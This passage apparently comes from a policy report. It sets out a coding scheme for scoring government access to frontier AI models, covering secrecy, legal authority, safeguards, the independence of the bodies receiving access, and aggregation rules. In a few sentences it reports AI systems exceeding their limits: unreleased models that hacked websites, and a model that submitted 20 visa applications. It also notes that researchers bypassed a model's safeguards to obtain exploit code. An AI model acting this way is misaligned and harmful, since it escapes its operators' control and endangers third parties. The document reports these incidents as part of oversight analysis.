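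Quillon could also publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string computed from a file, to prove that a version had not changed. Altering any part of the file produces a different string, so matching hashes show that the weights are identical without revealing them. A mismatch is much less informative, because a harmless change of file format would also cause one. The system prompt and classifiers need separate hashes, since a developer can change them without touching the weights.

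### Three kinds of secrecy

People who call a testing arrangement "confidential" may mean that outsiders can't read the agreement, that outsiders can't read the findings, or that the examiners can't share the findings with other officials. An arrangement can have any of these restrictions without the others. For instance, Quillon's first agreement had a secret annex, yet both sides published accounts of the tests.

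| Variable | Question | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Who can read the rules of access? | anyone, some developers, only the parties, U |
| Results | What does the public learn from the tests? | full reports, summaries, nothing, U |
| Onward sharing | Whom may the examiners tell? | nobody, their own government, named foreign partners, anyone, U |

If only part of an agreement is public, the coder makes one entry for each part. The entries are words because people might add up numbers.

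The coder should also note who decides what is published. According to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI's evaluators worked under a nondisclosure agreement before release and needed approval to publish, but could publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released model. OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic and xAI allowed publication after a company review that could lead to redactions. Google DeepMind's own experts took the evaluators' raw data, rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Readers therefore can't always tell whether a published summary contains the evaluator's conclusions or the developer's account of them.

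### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar first reported in the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told the American testing centre, then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the report attributes this to unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The sources tied it to growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected the centre to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies.

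Senator Ted Budd objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

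The halt is hardest to justify for those reports. There is a reasonable case for keeping an unreleased American model's capabilities secret, but anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models, so a report on them reveals much less that an attacker couldn't find out alone. It might still reveal how the government tests models, which could justify shortening the report but hardly withholding all of it.

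The pause was still in force five months later. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings. If it does, the entry for who controls publication would also need to change.

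Because of the halt, the code changes from "results" to "nothing" in June. The new entry carries a flag because the evidence is press reporting. The date of the instruction is not public, so the entry's start date is a range ending on 9 June. The codes for model access, timing and authority do not change.

The halt will still make the record less complete over time. Coders could learn from each public report which version the centre tested and what kind of access it had. Without new reports, they have to enter U for practice with newer models, even if the centre sees more of them than ever.

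### Why secrecy stays out of the depth score

An access score should not add points for openness or deduct them for secrecy, even though public rules are generally better than hidden ones. Suppose one office has full access of seven kinds under a secret agreement, so that its model access codes add up to 14. Another has full access of four kinds, for a total of 8, and publishes everything. If openness is worth up to six points, both offices score 14, and the totals don't show which is more likely to find a hidden backdoor.

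Secrecy also has no consistent effect on depth. A developer that expects the press to report every weakness has good reason to refuse access to a helpful-only model, but may agree if the findings are confidential. According to Hurel and colleagues, the alternative is that developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators can't get what they need. OpenAI shared early checkpoints while a nondisclosure agreement was in force, which fits this explanation, although the company might have shared them anyway.

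On the other hand, secrecy can hide how weak an arrangement is. An office that gets three days of queries can announce a "testing partnership", and if the terms and results are both secret, neither the legislature nor the press can find out how little it involves. Recording secrecy in separate fields, instead of applying a fixed deduction or bonus, avoids underrating the first kind of regime or overrating the second. Readers may still distrust a regime that nobody outside can check.

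### The American framework

The voluntary framework for testing frontier models is the hardest case for these rules. A White House official announced on 3 August 2026 that it was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework concerns the hacking abilities of advanced models, and talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The measures used in the tests and when companies would start using the framework were also secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

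*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 9 September the large companies had seen the framework, while most open-source developers had not. Knowing how the government will test their models lets the large companies prepare, while smaller rivals have to guess. A coalition from the left and right was calling for publication. The framework remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has a copy and whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

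A record dated 13 October 2026 would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | some developers | press reports, flagged |
| Results | U | no published rule |
| Onward sharing, developers and researchers | the NSA's director decides | the executive order |
| Onward sharing, foreign governments | U | open question, according to Conner |
| Model access, right, all nine kinds | U | framework unpublished |
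| Authority | no higher than 2 | participation is voluntary |
| Risk domains | cyberattacks, perhaps others | an official's description |

Because nine codes are unknown, the total for model access rights could be anywhere from 0 to 18. This wide range accurately reflects what the public knows.

Silence about a programme is some evidence that it is weak, since an administration would want to publicise a strong one. But an administration might also keep a strong programme quiet because the companies insisted or because the details would help an attacker. The coder can't tell which explanation is right, and entering a guess would make it look like a finding.

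Officials could publish only part of the document, releasing the kinds of access they may request, the notice periods and the rules on sharing while keeping the test questions, the threshold and the findings secret. A coder needs only the published part, and an attacker would probably gain little from knowing, say, that the government gets reasoning traces. The Federation of American Scientists argues more generally that decisions about AI should rest on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions, and a partial release would be a modest start.

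### Safeguards that permit deeper access

Developers can often grant more access if they have some protection against leaks and misuse. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and the advice of 39 experts to work out which protection suits which kind of access. Their report, for the defence think tank RUSI, lists seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
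- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that persists when it should have ended

They rate these risks for six types of access, from simple queries to the computers that run the model, and match them with technical, procedural and contractual controls, each assigned to the developer, the evaluator or both. Google supported the project. It covers only private evaluators of closed models, so its severity ratings may not apply to a government office with cleared staff and classified networks. The general approach should still apply, because a stolen password is just as dangerous there.

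The table lists safeguards from Charnock and colleagues and from the Future of Life Institute's survey, along with some of their drawbacks. Several of the drawbacks are inferences from how the safeguards work.

| Safeguard | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary accounts with minimal permissions | limits what a stolen password can open | examiners must ask for each extra permission |
| Secure room on the developer's premises | keeps files and model inside the building | vetting, escorts and travel; examiners may lack their usual tools |
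| Audit trail | shows who connected and what they did | may reveal the examiners' plans |
| No retention of test data | hides the examiners' questions from the developer | makes misuse harder to detect |
| Secure enclave | hides the model and the tests from the other side | all parties must be online at the same time |
| Zero-knowledge proof | proves a statement about data without revealing the data | too inefficient for very large computations |

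Two of these safeguards conflict. A developer that hands over a helpful-only model wants to log every prompt in case an examiner misuses the model, but the examiner wants no log, so that the developer can't prepare its next model for the tests. The EU Code largely favours examiners, since signatories promise not to store or analyse the content of test runs without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said in the survey that they neither log nor keep test data, and OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible.

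A possible compromise is to log who connected, when, and how many queries they sent, but not the text of the queries. The developer could then notice an account that was active at three in the morning or sent ten times the expected number of prompts, but would miss a careful insider who asked one dangerous question. For classified tests, a government may reject even this logging, and might then have to accept less access or run the model on its own machines.

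Safeguards don't lower a depth code unless they limit what examiners can find out, but they can lower the timing code because they take time to set up. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may have too few people who know how to run the safeguards, and suggest appointing a liaison and using standard procedures to shorten negotiations. If Quillon offers its next model 24 business days before release but needs eight of those days to vet the Office's staff, the first test runs 16 business days before release and the code is 1. If Quillon vets the same people in advance, the code is 2.

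## Who may demand access, and for what purpose

The authority code records whether a developer had a choice about granting access. To set it, a coder asks whether the developer can refuse, what happens if it does, and who decides. The code is separate from safeguards such as vetting, secure rooms and audit logs, which make access safer once a developer has agreed to it.

### The five steps

| Code | Can the developer refuse? | What happens if it does | Who decides |
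|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | nobody has agreed to anything or has any power to ask | nothing | nobody |
| 1 (case-by-case consent) | yes, for every model | nothing in law | the developer, each time |
| 2 (standing written agreement) | only by breaking or ending the agreement | whatever the agreement provides | both sides, when they sign |
| 3 (legal power to demand) | not lawfully | a court can order it to comply | the public body, then a court |
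| 4 (legal power backed by penalties) | not lawfully | a fine, a ban on sale or another penalty for the refusal itself | the public body, subject to appeal |

These tests are a new proposal, and most of the difficulty is in choosing between neighbouring codes. A body confirmed to have no legal power to demand access, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can't be coded 3 or 4. The institute's overall code is still above 0, because developers agree to share models with it.

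Some agreements between developers and governments only describe how testing will work if the developer offers a model. These score 1 because the developer remains free to offer nothing. To score 2, an agreement must commit the developer before anyone asks for a particular model.

The line between 3 and 4 depends on whether a body can punish refusal directly. Some bodies have to persuade a court to order compliance, and the developer is punished only if it disobeys the court. It can argue for months while its model is on sale. A body that can fine the developer for the refusal itself has much more leverage.

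The code applies to one kind of access at a time, so a regulator may score 4 for access to documents and 1 for access to the model those documents describe.

### Powers not written for AI

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency asked each company for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, in a demand more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Twelve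 days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices involving any product. It can't fine a company for ignoring a demand and has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, so the authority code is 3.

That 3 covers information and not the model. The reports do not mention any request to query a model or inspect its weights. A lawyer might argue that a demand for documents can reach weights because they are files, but the authority code for model access is U until someone settles the point.

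The demands may go further than a testing agreement by giving officials information about internal deployments, which governments mostly depend on companies to volunteer. The documents could cover such deployments because some of the incidents that prompted official concern involved unreleased models that hacked websites. But an investigation like this usually begins after something has gone wrong, and the questions have to relate to a possible violation. For example, the FTC can ask whether Anthropic misled customers about its safeguards, but it would find it harder to justify asking whether an unreleased model could help design a pathogen.

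The scheme counts general powers to demand documents, such as those of courts and consumer agencies, because leaving them out would omit the FTC's demands, which are among the clearest uses of compulsion against frontier developers so far. Nearly every country has such powers, so nearly every country would score a 3. The scheme therefore gives each general power its own record and marks the legal basis as "general" or "specific to AI", so that readers can leave the general powers out. Even after an agency makes a demand, the code for practice remains U until someone confirms what the companies handed over.

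### Stopping a model without examining it

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter from the US government on 12 June 2026 ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern. The two models, released three days earlier, shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to a few trusted organisations. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

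The government didn't publish the letter, so the best evidence comes from the people who sent or received it. A US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

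The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the legal grounds for the department's letter to Anthropic. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access. It relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about goods that might end up with foreign military intelligence. An early commentary, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), guessed the right statute but linked the letter to a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but a record based on it would have been wrong.

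Neither Anthropic nor Mayer Brown mentions any duty to hand over the models, their weights or any test results. The letter therefore doesn't raise any access code. It counts instead as a power to act, which the scheme records in its description of the recipient. (Export law does let officials demand records and testimony when they enforce it, so a coder shouldn't enter a confirmed absence of legal power over information. But nothing shows that they used that power here.)

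Officials did examine the models, with Anthropic's consent and through other channels. Anthropic says the US government and the British institute helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that researchers from the American testing centre had since tested both the old safeguards and an improved set, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only public source for this assessment, because the centre had been told to stop publishing its reviews.

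The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that every other model it tried, including much less capable ones, could write the same exploit. The government has not published its own analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether officials disagreed with this claim or had other reasons. If Anthropic's account is right, a private company's finding led to the halt, rather than the government's own testing.

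A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The controls ended on 30 June. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) classifies the episode as an "export ban" under international trade. That seems right, and it is another reason not to count the episode as a testing rule.

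The government's authority to send the letter is also in dispute. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would grant the power over remote access that the government assumed it already had when it sent the letter. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside. When a power is disputed, the coder should enter what the legal text supports, mark the entry "contested", and revise it if a court rules.

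### When refusing is lawful but risky

As far as the public record shows, Anthropic was still legally free to withhold its next model from government testers after the controls ended, but refusing would have been a considerable risk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and that the department could reimpose restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments. The same day, Anthropic promised designated government partners "expanded early access" to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security.

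The scheme scores this threat as a 2 because no published rule reimposes the licence requirement for refusing access, and outsiders don't know whether the "protocols" include access at all. Two coders would also weigh the threat differently, and a new Commerce Secretary could drop it without changing any document. There is still a good argument for a 4, since a threat from someone who has already carried it out once works much like a penalty.

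Instead, a separate field records pressure, with these entries:

- **None known.**
- **Inducement:** cooperation brings contracts, status or early information.
- **Threat:** an official or a document links a penalty to a lack of cooperation.
- **U:** the evidence does not settle it.

Anthropic's record after 30 June is scored 2 and coded "threat". Inducements are harder to document. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that giving the US government early access can help a company win public contracts. It also argues that a company has little leverage to refuse when the Pentagon has just named it a "supply-chain risk", as it did Anthropic. The argument is plausible, but a coder needs evidence about the specific company before entering "inducement".

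OpenAI's case is less clear. Two weeks after the June letter, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process wasn't quite optimal. OpenAI may have complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, or because it thought the request sensible, so the pressure entry is U. The request concerned who could use the model, not who could examine it, so it doesn't affect the access codes.

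Official language can also make a voluntary arrangement sound compulsory. On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and that this was "not optional". Anthropic had just reported, among other things, that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, called the declaration a mandate but noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear.

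The declaration cites no statute, but it refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. If the memorandum contains a promise to report incidents, the code for those reports is 2; otherwise it is 1. The warning that delay "will not be tolerated" goes in the pressure field. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the June executive order as voluntary in form, but its subtitle includes the phrase "mandatory implications". The scheme bases the authority code on the order's form and records the implications as pressure.

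### Who receives the access

The same access can lead to very different results depending on who gets it. The scheme sorts recipients into five types and uses "other executive body" for anything else, such as the Commerce Department or the White House task force.

| Type | Example | Usual power to act on findings |
|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | the American and British centres | none of its own |
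| Regulator | the FTC, the EU AI Office | orders, fines or lawsuits |
| Intelligence agency | the NSA | varies, and may be secret |
| Legislature | the US Congress | new laws, hearings and budgets |
| Court | the court hearing the challenge to the June letter | binding orders, but only in cases that someone brings |

A body's type doesn't establish what it can do, so power to act has a separate entry, which can be "own", "through a parent body", "none" or U. The American testing centre cannot stop a model itself, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which stopped Fable 5. The centre's findings could reach an official who has that power, so its entry is "through a parent body". A testing institute whose parent can only publish advice would get "none".

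Enforcement powers can make developers less willing to grant voluntary access. RUSI notes that the EU AI Office has published statutory powers to request information and evaluate models, but that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. A testing institute without enforcement powers may get more access. A depth score that included points for enforcement powers would hide this trade-off.

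Access can also pass from one body to another. In April 2026 British intelligence agencies said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The coder needs separate records for the institute and the intelligence agencies, with a note that the agencies got access through the institute. A single record for Britain would list the recipient as a testing institute and omit the intelligence agencies.

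### How independent the recipient is

Independence matters because someone may want to soften an unwelcome finding. The scheme proposes three entries, plus U:

- **Protected:** the law stops political leaders from changing the body's findings or dismissing its head at will.
- **Attached:** the body belongs to a ministry or department but decides its own findings.
- **Directed:** political officials can change or block individual findings.

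The formal position and the practice need separate entries here too. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the White House task force, which deals with the same companies the FTC is investigating. This does not show that the White House directs the investigation, but the coder should note the connection because it will not appear in the legal rules on the agency's independence.

The American testing centre is a harder case. The November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but also says the White House asked staff to report to it informally. The centre was already in a weak position. In April its director was hired and fired within days, the replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since also been its acting director.

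Supporters of the arrangement argue that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right about the money, but the White House could still alter the findings of a better-funded centre, so their argument does not answer the critics.

The entry is "attached" on paper but should probably be "directed" in practice. The change should date from June rather than November, because administration officials told the centre in June to pause its public reports. An office that can block a report already controls what the public learns from it. The entry carries a flag because both pieces of evidence are press reports with unnamed sources. No report so far describes anyone altering a finding.

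### The NSA's double role

The NSA collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, Mingyan Liu objected to the NSA both designing the classified test and deciding which models meet the threshold, because no outsider has the expertise to catch an error.

The criticism needs a small qualification. McDermott explains that the NSA designs the test with the Treasury and the cyberdefence agency CISA, and that the director has to consult other offices before deciding. But they all belong to the same executive branch, and the director still makes the final decision.

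Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The added step would take time, though Liu considers the delay manageable. The assessors would be independent of developers, but less clearly independent of the NSA, which is also part of the Defense Department. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early, which would be useful whoever does the assessing.

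The NSA wants access to more than the models that meet the threshold. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). According to the article, "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running a version on government systems, or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or disclose whether any had shared an unreleased model. The remark is evidence of what the agency wants, so it does not change any code for right or practice.

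### Oversight or the state's own use

Some access may do more for a government's own power than for public oversight of AI. RUSI's commentary comes closest to making this argument, when it warns that a narrow circle is settling questions of access as matters of national security, on terms nobody else can see. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The version of a model that is best for testing, with its safeguards off, is also the best version for hacking and espionage.
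2. The agency that receives it has operations that would benefit.
3. Outsiders cannot see the terms of access or the results.
4. An agency that outsiders cannot check will put its own operations first.

If all four hold, deeper access can strengthen a state without telling the public anything about the risks.

The claim that one version suits both examining and spying is convincing for cyberattacks, because a helpful-only model that finds software flaws for an examiner will also find them for a spy. The claim is weaker for biological weapons, because a signals intelligence agency has little use for a pathogen.

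There is plenty of evidence that the NSA's operations would benefit. The agency has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. By June 2026, about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model for intelligence work, though Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) notes that its use in offensive missions was unconfirmed. In September, Defense One (2026) reported that an official expected analysts to soon use AI to assess scattered information far more quickly. The secrecy is also well documented, since the threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished.

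The last premise is the doubtful one, because it is a prediction about motives. An agency that wants models for its own use has a reason to set the threshold low, which would bring more models into the testing programme. The conflict is more likely to affect what happens to the findings. If a test reveals that a model is very good at breaking into foreign networks, the agency may prefer to keep the method and the model's ability secret, even if other people need a warning. Kosiba said that humans will check the agency's use of AI against surveillance law and internal rules. Those checks may prevent unlawful spying, but they don't require the agency to tell anyone what it has learned about a model.

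Defenders of the NSA's role reply that only security agencies know how real intruders work and which weaknesses matter, and that they have cleared staff and networks on which to test a model. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours (Defense One, 2026). A civilian testing centre could hardly have run that test, and a government would want to know such an alarming result before an enemy did.

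The NSA's skill at breaking into networks is a strong reason to have it test models. It is a weaker reason to let the agency's director make the final decision, and no reason to keep rules secret when they reveal no test questions. It also doesn't qualify the agency to judge whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

### Recording purpose and capacity

The scheme records purpose as "examine", "use", "both" or "unclear". The code is "examine" if the terms of access call for a judgement about the model, such as how dangerous it is or how well its safeguards work, and "use" if the agency only wants the model's output for other work.

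| Access | Purpose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing centre, Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | examine | staff tried to get past the safeguards |
| Federal customers, GPT-5.6, from August 2026 | use | an enterprise service for office work and similar tasks |
| NSA, Mythos | both | it tests what the model can do and also works for the agency |
| British intelligence agencies, Mythos | unclear | they said only that they had access |
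| NSA, "all the models" | unclear | an official's wish, with several possible meanings |

*NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency's strategy is meant to evaluate models and to speed up its AI purchases. If the NSA gets access on those terms, the last entry would probably become "both".

Records marked "use" stay in the dataset but do not count towards depth or breadth. For records marked "unclear", the coder reports a range, with one figure that includes them and one that excludes them. Keeping the "use" records lets the coder date a change of purpose, for example if an agency that bought a model to defend its networks later starts testing it for the government.

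The June letter also affected use and examination differently. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, while the testing centre continued to examine safeguards with Anthropic's help. A record that combined the two would show American access both falling and rising.

The scheme records the recipient's capacity, meaning the number of technical staff, the computing available for tests, and the number of people and rooms cleared for classified work. It also records who supplies each of these. The American testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year, hiring 40 would use the entire budget, with no money left for computing.

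Developers can fill some of the gap. In June 2026 Anthropic offered the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, along with technical staff to work with the evaluators. This may well lead to better tests, but an office that needs such help depends on the company it is examining and could lose much of its capacity if relations worsened. The coder should therefore enter "supplied by the developer" next to any such staff or computing.

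Neither staffing nor purpose belongs in the authority code, which describes only what a developer must do when officials ask. Suppose that, in one budget, Ruritania's parliament lets its Office demand any model and fine developers that refuse, but cuts the Office's technical staff from 40 to 12. The authority code rises from 2 to 4. If the code included staffing, it might stay at 2, and a minister reading it would not know whether to draft another law or hire 28 people. If parliament later gave the power to the country's signals intelligence agency, which wanted the models for its own operations, developers would face the same demand and fine, so the authority code would stay at 4 and the purpose entry would change to "use".

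## Turning codes into scores and checking that coders agree

If the Ruritanian Office's authority code rises while its staff shrinks, a minister may want a total score to judge whether access improved overall. Calculating one requires deciding how to turn codes into numbers and how to combine the numbers, and either decision can reverse a ranking. The total is also of little use if a second coder would have entered different codes from the same documents.

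### What rescaling assumes

The codes are only ranks, so an authority code of 4 doesn't mean twice as much authority as a 2. The scales also differ in length, so the usual approach is to divide each code by the highest possible code on its scale, which makes every scale run from 0 to 1. Timing codes become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and authority codes become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

This division makes two assumptions that don't come from the documents the coder read. It assumes that all the steps on a scale are the same size, so that moving from nothing to case-by-case consent is worth as much as moving from a written agreement to a legal power. It also assumes that the tops of different scales are worth the same, so that a power backed by fines counts as much as full access to the model.

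Spacing the codes equally between 0 and 1 can affect which office ranks first. Suppose office P gets comprehensive information about training data and none about internal tests (codes 3 and 0), while office Q gets minimal information about both (1 and 1). With equal spacing, P averages 0.5 and Q 0.33. Someone who thinks the first disclosure is the most valuable might set "minimal" at 0.6 instead of 0.33, which raises Q's average to 0.6 and puts it ahead of P. Both scales keep the codes in the same order, so the codes alone give no basis for choosing between them.

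Published indices also assume that every step on a scale is worth the same. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* rates AI models from 0 to 3 on several aspects of openness, adds up the ratings, for a maximum of 18, and converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. On its scale for access to weights, a developer gains one point for lifting limits on which tokens its API reveals, and one more for publishing the weights. Equal steps may be good enough for customers comparing products, but for an examiner the second step is far bigger than the first.

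### Three rules and two winners

Two invented regimes are scored from 0 to 1 on four dimensions. Each score is an average over many records, so it can fall between the steps of a scale. For example, an authority score of 0.1 could come from ten records, four coded 1 and six coded 0.

| | Model access | Information | Timing | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Regime B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

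Regime A gives examiners deep, early access that developers can end almost at will. Regime B gives them less, on firmer legal ground. Three common aggregation rules, with *x*₁ to *x*₄ standing for the four scores, rank them like this:

| Rule | Formula | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄) / 4 | 0.575 | 0.50 | A |
| Geometric mean | (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ × *x*₄)^(1/4) | 0.44 | 0.49 | B |
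| Minimum | the smallest of the four | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |

Under the arithmetic mean, a high score on one item makes up for a low score on another, so A's early access to the models offsets its lack of authority. The mean suits an official who wants to know how much examiners can find out this year, while developers are still cooperating.

With the geometric mean, a high score on one dimension compensates less for a low score on another. Doubling a score of 0.1 raises the total as much as doubling a score of 0.4, so a regime gains most by improving its weakest dimension. This rule fits the view that deep access is worth much less if a developer can withdraw it next month.

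Taking the minimum is the strictest method, because high scores can't make up for a low one. It fits a worst-case view of oversight, in which a developer with something to hide will exploit the weakest part of the regime. However, raising any score other than the lowest leaves the total unchanged. If A's information score rose from 0.6 to 1, its total would stay at 0.1.

The two rules under which B wins, the geometric mean and the minimum, both give an office a score of 0 if any of its codes is 0. An office that has only downloaded a model with published weights may have an authority code of 0, for example. Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't help much, because the score then depends heavily on the number chosen. An office with three perfect scores has a geometric mean of 0.32 if its authority code is 0.01, and 0.18 if it is 0.001.

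### Where weights come from

The ranking under the arithmetic mean also depends on the weights. If authority gets more than about 35 percent of the total weight and the other three dimensions share the rest equally, B ranks above A under that rule too.

Weights can also arise by accident. The scheme has nine codes for model access, six for information and one each for timing and authority. A coder who rescaled all seventeen and averaged them would give model access 53 percent of the weight and authority 6 percent, only because the codebook divides model access more finely. Something like this happened when Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the Biden administration. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted each one equally. Public reporting therefore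 counts three and a half times as much as rewards for outsiders who report flaws, because it has seven indicators and rewards have two. It is safer to score each dimension first and then combine the scores using deliberately chosen weights.

Economists have had this problem since they began to measure central bank independence, or how free a central bank is from politicians. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) coded the laws of up to 72 countries on 16 variables, each from 0 to 1. A governor's term of more than eight years scored 1, a term of six to eight years 0.75, and so on down to 0 for less than four years. They gave 50 percent of the weight to limits on lending to the government, 20 percent to the governor's position, and 15 percent each to control over policy and the bank's stated objectives. They said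 they chose the weights they found "most plausible", and they checked that equal weights produced a very similar index.

Researchers who scored the legal independence of central banks could also test their index against inflation, which independent central banks are supposed to keep down. Higher scores went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. No comparable test exists for government access, because nobody knows how many dangerous capabilities examiners missed. The weights in an access index are therefore judgements about what matters, and the most a coder can do is publish them and show how much they can change before the ranking changes.

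### Law and practice in central banking

The central bank research is also the best evidence for scoring legal rights separately from practice. Argentina's legal score for the 1980s was 0.40, above the median, and its law gave the central bank governor a four-year term. In practice, governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed, and they lasted about a year on average between 1950 and 1989.

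To measure practice more widely, Cukierman and colleagues counted how often central bank governors changed. They also sent a questionnaire to monetary policy specialists and got usable answers for 23 countries. The rank correlation between the legal index and governor turnover was zero. The legal index's rank correlation with the questionnaire was 0.04 overall and 0.33 among industrial countries. Italy scored 0.25 on its law and 0.73 on the questionnaire.

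Cukierman and colleagues concluded that the measures should be combined, since each captured something the others missed. Combining them makes sense if they are all noisy readings of a single quantity. An access index should instead have separate totals for rights and practice, because the gap between the two is often the main thing a reader needs to know, and an average would hide it.

Their dating rule would work badly for an access index. They entered one code per decade, based on the law in force for at least half of it, which was reasonable for statutes that rarely change. That rule would leave out the British institute's 17 days without new American models and most of the other changes since 2023. Some newer research uses dated events instead. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (2026) uses a dataset of 132 changes of governor to study what happens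 when politicians replace a governor for political reasons. An access index can likewise record dated changes in what examiners received.

### Unknown codes

As with the breadth counts, a U turns a total into a range. The lower end treats every U as 0 and the upper end treats it as the highest possible code. If A's authority were unknown, its totals would be:

| Rule | A, lowest | A, highest | B |
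|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
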